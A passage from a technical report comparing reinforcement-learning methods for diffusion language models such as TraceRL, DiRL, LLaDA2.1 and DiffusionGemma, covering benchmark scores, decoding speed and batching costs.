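| TraDo-8B-Instruct | TraceRL | 92.3 | 78.5 | 13.3 |
| TraDo-8B-Thinking | TraceRL and long worked solutions | 94.2 | 87.4 | 35.5 |
| DiRL-8B-Instruct | GLM-4.6 solutions, then DiPO | 93.1 | 85.1 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (autoregressive) | | 89.9 | 74.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-8B (autoregressive, with long reasoning) | | 96.1 | 96.4 | 76.7 |

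Wang and colleagues report that TraceRL alone added 1.2 points on GSM8K and 4.2 on MATH500, where it put TraDo-8B-Instruct 4.5 points ahead of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The gain was larger on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench-V2, where accuracy rose from 18.5% to 25.9%.

The two diffusion models that scored above 85% on MATH500 were both trained on long worked solutions as well as with rewards. (The TraceRL paper gives TraDo-8B-Thinking 87.4% in its results table but 85.8% in its text.) DiRL's main results table has no score for the model after supervised training alone, so the table does not show how much the 40 reinforcement-learning updates contributed. DiRL-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH500 problems averaged 1,917 tokens, compared with 618 for TraDo-8B-Instruct, and this longer reasoning probably accounts for much of its lead.

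Both papers use Qwen2.5 as their main autoregressive comparison, which makes the diffusion models look closer to the state of the art than they are. Qwen3-8B beats TraDo-8B-Thinking by 9 points on MATH500 and by 41 on AIME 2024. Qwen3 could reason at greater length, with a context of 32,768 tokens against DiRL's limit of about 8,000, so the gap does not measure the effect of diffusion alone. But it shows that the models built on SDAR have not recovered the full ability of the Qwen3 model they came from.

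TraceRL also made decoding more parallel. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the 4-billion-parameter model went from 2.28 to 2.63 tokens per denoising step on MATH500. Its answers also grew longer, so steps per problem fell only from 240 to 229. For the 8-billion-parameter model, longer answers outweighed the faster decoding, and steps per problem rose from 228 to 240.

Training can also adapt a model to larger blocks, so the sampler can fill more positions at once. When Wang and colleagues had the smaller SDAR model generate text in blocks of eight, its MATH500 accuracy fell from 67.4% to 60.2%. After 100 updates with TraceRL, the first 60 using rollouts in blocks of four, its accuracy with blocks of eight rose to 67.7%.

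### Comparing methods across papers

The survey by Ma and colleagues covers methods up to August 2026 and collects scores for about 30 of them. The following table shows some of these scores. IGPO, which this report has not discussed yet, inserts parts of a correct solution into the model's rollouts as hints, so that fewer rollouts fail.

| Method | Base model | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
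| None | LLaDA | 78.2 | 36.2 | 49.4 |
| d1 | LLaDA | 82.1 | 40.2 | 39.0 |
| wd1 | LLaDA | 82.3 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| SPG | LLaDA | 86.1 | 41.8 | 41.5 |
| AGRPO | LLaDA | 88.1 | 42.0 | |
| BGPO | LLaDA | 84.3 | 45.7 | 47.6 |
| IGPO | LLaDA | 86.4 | 47.4 | |
| ESPO | LLaDA, Dream | 83.7 | 43.4 | 50.0 |
| GDSD | LLaDA, Dream | 86.4 | 44.6 | 45.7 |
| Mask-Aware Policy Gradients | LLaDA, Dream | 87.1 | 52.9 | 44.0 |
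| Coupled-GRPO | DiffuCoder | | | 73.2 |
| StableDRL | LLaDA, SDAR | 92.4 | 79.2 | |
| DiRL | SDAR | 93.1 | 85.1 | |
| TraceRL (TraDo-8B-Thinking) | SDAR | 94.2 | 87.4 | |

This table can't be used to rank the algorithms, because the papers use different prompts, answer lengths and numbers of denoising steps, and some update all the weights while others train only small adapters. The survey also takes the best result from each paper, which favours papers that tried more settings. In the HumanEval column, six of the trained models score below LLaDA's 49.4%, but this doesn't show that reinforcement learning made them worse, because the baseline comes from LLaDA's own paper and the other papers may have tested their models differently.

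When a method was applied to several base models, its best score may come from any of them. The 52.9% for Mask-Aware Policy Gradients may come from Dream, since the method scored 42.2% with LLaDA on 256-token answers. StableDRL's maths scores almost certainly come from SDAR.

Most of the gap between MATH500 scores in the 40s and those in the 80s existed before reinforcement learning. SDAR-8B scored 74.3% without it, 38 points above LLaDA's 36.2%. Against the survey's baseline, the methods in the table that use only LLaDA gained between 3 and 11 points, while TraceRL by itself added about 4 points to SDAR.

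SDAR's advantage may come from the knowledge it inherits from Qwen3 rather than from its blocks, since LLaDA learned everything from its own diffusion training. But inherited knowledge doesn't fully explain the gap, because Dream inherits from Qwen2.5 and scored only 38.7% in the TraceRL tests. A fairer comparison would run one algorithm with the same data and settings on several base models, including the improved 8-billion-parameter LLaDA from 2026.

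### LLaDA2.1: reinforcement learning at 100 billion parameters

*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to block-wise models with 16 and 100 billion parameters. These models can edit text they have already written. At each step, the sampler fills a mask if the top token's probability exceeds one threshold, and replaces an existing token if a different token's probability exceeds a second threshold. To teach the models to edit, the developers trained them on text with random wrong tokens as well as masks. An optional setting also lets the models revise earlier blocks.

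The reinforcement-learning method, EBPO, uses one importance ratio for the whole answer, as ESPO does, and estimates it with the ELBO:

log ρ ≈ sum over noise levels n of { wₙ · sum over blocks of [ log p(block) under the current model − log p(block) under the old model ] }

Here wₙ is the weight of each noise level. With the two-copy arrangement, one pass per noise level covers every block. The amount of scoring therefore doesn't depend on how many steps the model took, which is useful when edits can add steps. However, EBPO's random masks don't match the sampler's own states, a problem DiPO avoids.

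The larger LLaDA2.1 model has a fast mode with a low threshold for filling masks and a slower mode with a higher one. Averaged over 33 benchmarks, the fast mode scored 72.3 at 5.93 tokens per forward pass, and the slower mode scored 73.5 at 3.64. The previous version, LLaDA2.0, scored 72.4 at 3.08. Two autoregressive models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Ling-flash-2.0, scored 73.1 and 71.5, so the diffusion model was roughly level with them. These figures do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because LLaDA2.1 also differs from LLaDA2.0 in how it edits and how it was trained to edit.

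### DiffusionGemma: training for reward and speed together

*DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) announced Google's diffusion model on 10 June 2026 and claimed that it generates text up to four times as fast. Google converted it from Gemma 4, an autoregressive model that uses 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token. The conversion used less than 10% of Gemma 4's training tokens and had two stages. First, supervised training taught the model to denoise 256-token canvases. The second stage combined reinforcement learning with distillation of the sampler.

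After the first stage, the model wrote good answers with a limit of 192 denoising steps per canvas. With the final limit of 48, it often repeated itself. On one physics question, it derived the correct energy formula, checked it three more times and then wrote closing parentheses until it ran out of tokens. On a biology question, it began with sound reasoning and then repeated the digit 1. These loops also made the step count a misleading measure of efficiency. When the model repeats itself, it assigns very high probability to the next token, so entropy collapses and the sampler stops early, even though the answer has failed.

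In the second stage, the model is its own teacher. It generates rollouts with a high limit on denoising steps and only a mild reduction in temperature, which gives better answers than fast decoding would. Each update uses these rollouts to make high-reward answers more likely and to train the model to produce the same quality in fewer steps. The prompts cover maths, code, instruction following and general helpfulness, with and without written reasoning.

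The teacher also gets faster during training. As updates reduce the entropy of the model's predictions, its sampler meets the stopping rule earlier, so the model then learns from rollouts with fewer steps. In the published training curves, reward rises while the number of steps falls. After the reward levels off, further training still makes the model faster.

Lower entropy may also mean that the model drops some valid answers, as in the New York and Los Angeles example, and the benchmark scores do not measure variety.

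This stage raised accuracy by 10 points on the average of GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench-v6. Tokens per forward pass rose from 5 to nearly 20 and answers became almost half as long, so the model needed roughly an eighth as many passes per answer. With TraDo, answers grew longer instead, as they usually do when autoregressive models learn from rewards. Google also lists the shorter answers as a limitation, since longer reasoning usually improves accuracy. The final model still repeats itself occasionally, but much less often than before.

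*DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives formulas for the supervised losses but not for the joint objective. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how Google estimates the probability of a rollout, what baseline it subtracts from the reward, or how it balances reward against distillation. Google has also not published a run with only one of the two objectives, so the 10-point gain can only be attributed to both together. Some of it may come simply from teaching the model to avoid loops with fewer steps.

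### Accuracy against Gemma 4 and other diffusion models

DiffusionGemma can still write one token at a time because it has the same architecture as Gemma 4. This allows an unusually direct comparison of two ways of decoding with the same weights. The scores below are from *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 ran with written reasoning on, Mercury 2 at high reasoning effort, and LLaDA2.1 in its fast mode.

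| | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, autoregressive | Gemma 4 | Mercury 2 | LLaDA2.1, 100B | Nemotron Diffusion, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 80.0 | 40.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 75.2 | 68.7 | 47.0 |
| LiveCodeBench-v6 | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 79.4 | 39.4 | 28.6 |
| HumanEval | 94.5 | 98.2 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 90.2 | 86.0 |
| Average answer length, tokens | 4,001 | 5,184 | 7,207 | 3,882 | 4,371 | 941 |
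| Tokens per forward pass | 19.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 | | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Tokens per second, one request | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 600 | 375 | 49 |

On AIME 2026, switching DiffusionGemma from diffusion to autoregressive decoding recovers 15.1 of the 19.2 points it lost to Gemma 4. The remaining 4.1 points come from the changes to the weights. AIME is an extreme case. Over the seven benchmarks that Google ran on every model, DiffusionGemma averages 80.8 with diffusion and 86.3 with autoregressive decoding, compared with 89.3 for Gemma 4, so the decoding method accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. On LiveCodeBench-v6 it accounts for less than a third. The two decoding methods also produce answers of different lengths, so comparing them on the same weights does not isolate the effect of drawing tokens in parallel.

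Mercury 2 beats Gemma 4 on AIME 2026 and LiveCodeBench-v6, which shows that a diffusion language model can compete with a strong autoregressive one. Inception has not disclosed Mercury 2's size, and Google could test the model only through a public interface. Google estimates that it generates 600 tokens per second, while Inception reports roughly 1,000 on newer NVIDIA hardware.

The figures for the two open competitors need more caution. In Google's tests, LLaDA2.1 scored only 45.0% on GSM8K and 6.8% on a multilingual version, despite solving 80% of the much harder AIME problems. Bie and colleagues report 89.2% in the same mode on GSM-Plus, a variation of GSM8K, so the low scores probably come from a problem with prompts or answer formats. Nemotron Diffusion averaged 1.8 tokens per forward pass in Google's tests but 5.4 in tests by Sahoo and colleagues, who used a mode that drafts tokens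 by diffusion and checks them autoregressively.

### Where the speed advantage ends

When a GPU serves a single request, it spends most of its time moving weights and cached vectors from memory, leaving much of its computing power idle. Processing 256 positions therefore takes far less than 256 times as long as processing one. On an H100, a denoising step of DiffusionGemma takes 3.2 times as much GPU time as a one-token step of Gemma 4 but yields about 20 tokens. The step would take less time if the model were not a mixture of experts. Gemma 4 loads 8 experts (specialised sub-networks) per layer for one token, while a canvas of 256 tokens uses about 84 different ones.

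Gemma 4's speed of 303 tokens per second in the table already includes the speedup from multi-token prediction, in which a small drafting model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. DiffusionGemma generates tokens almost five times as fast and gives shorter answers, so at these average rates it finishes a typical answer in 2.7 seconds, compared with 24 seconds for Gemma 4.

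DiffusionGemma's speed advantage shrinks as more requests share the GPU. Batching lets an autoregressive model load its weights once and produce one token for each request, using computing power that would otherwise be idle. DiffusionGemma has little idle computing power to use because it processes each position of a full canvas about 13 times, compared with once in ordinary autoregressive decoding. At around 32 simultaneous requests, Gemma 4 starts to produce more text in total. Google had not optimised DiffusionGemma's software for large batches, so that number could change.

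Sahoo and colleagues found the same pattern on an H200 GPU with outputs of 8,192 tokens. DiffusionGemma generated 836 tokens per second for one request and only 1,136 in total with the largest batch that fit in memory. Their own 8-billion-parameter model, Uno, rose from 405 to 5,255 tokens per second. Uno is an autoregressive model with small diffusion adapters, which draft several tokens at once for the original weights to accept or reject.

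### Large batches of rollouts

Reinforcement learning usually generates rollouts in large batches, so a model that is fast for one user may be slow to train. TraceRL samples 32 answers to each of 128 problems, or 4,096 rollouts per round. Spread over 64 GPUs, this is 64 requests per GPU, twice the number at which DiffusionGemma loses its speed advantage. The disadvantage would be greater early in training, because at 5 tokens per forward pass the network processes each position about 50 times.

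This is an inference from tests of serving speed, not a measurement of training costs, although Sahoo and colleagues also argue that slower rollouts at large batch sizes make diffusion models more expensive to train. The effect could be smaller because rollouts vary in length, and diffusion should be faster again when only a few long answers in a batch remain unfinished. DiffusionGemma also writes fewer tokens per answer, which could reduce the effect further. On the averages above, Gemma 4 would need to produce 1.8 times as many tokens per second to finish the same number of rollouts in the same time.

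Diffusion can also speed up reinforcement learning for an autoregressive model. Uno trains only the autoregressive weights on rewards and uses frozen diffusion adapters to draft rollouts faster. Because the autoregressive weights check every draft, the rollouts follow the autoregressive model's exact distribution, and standard algorithms such as GRPO work without an approximate likelihood. Training took up to 40% less time, or up to about 29% less if the reported "40% end-to-end training speedup" refers to speed rather than time. The adapters' tokens per forward pass fell by only 6%, even though the autoregressive weights had changed. The speedup was greatest for maths and code, and smaller for tool use and web search, where the model spends much of its time waiting for tools.
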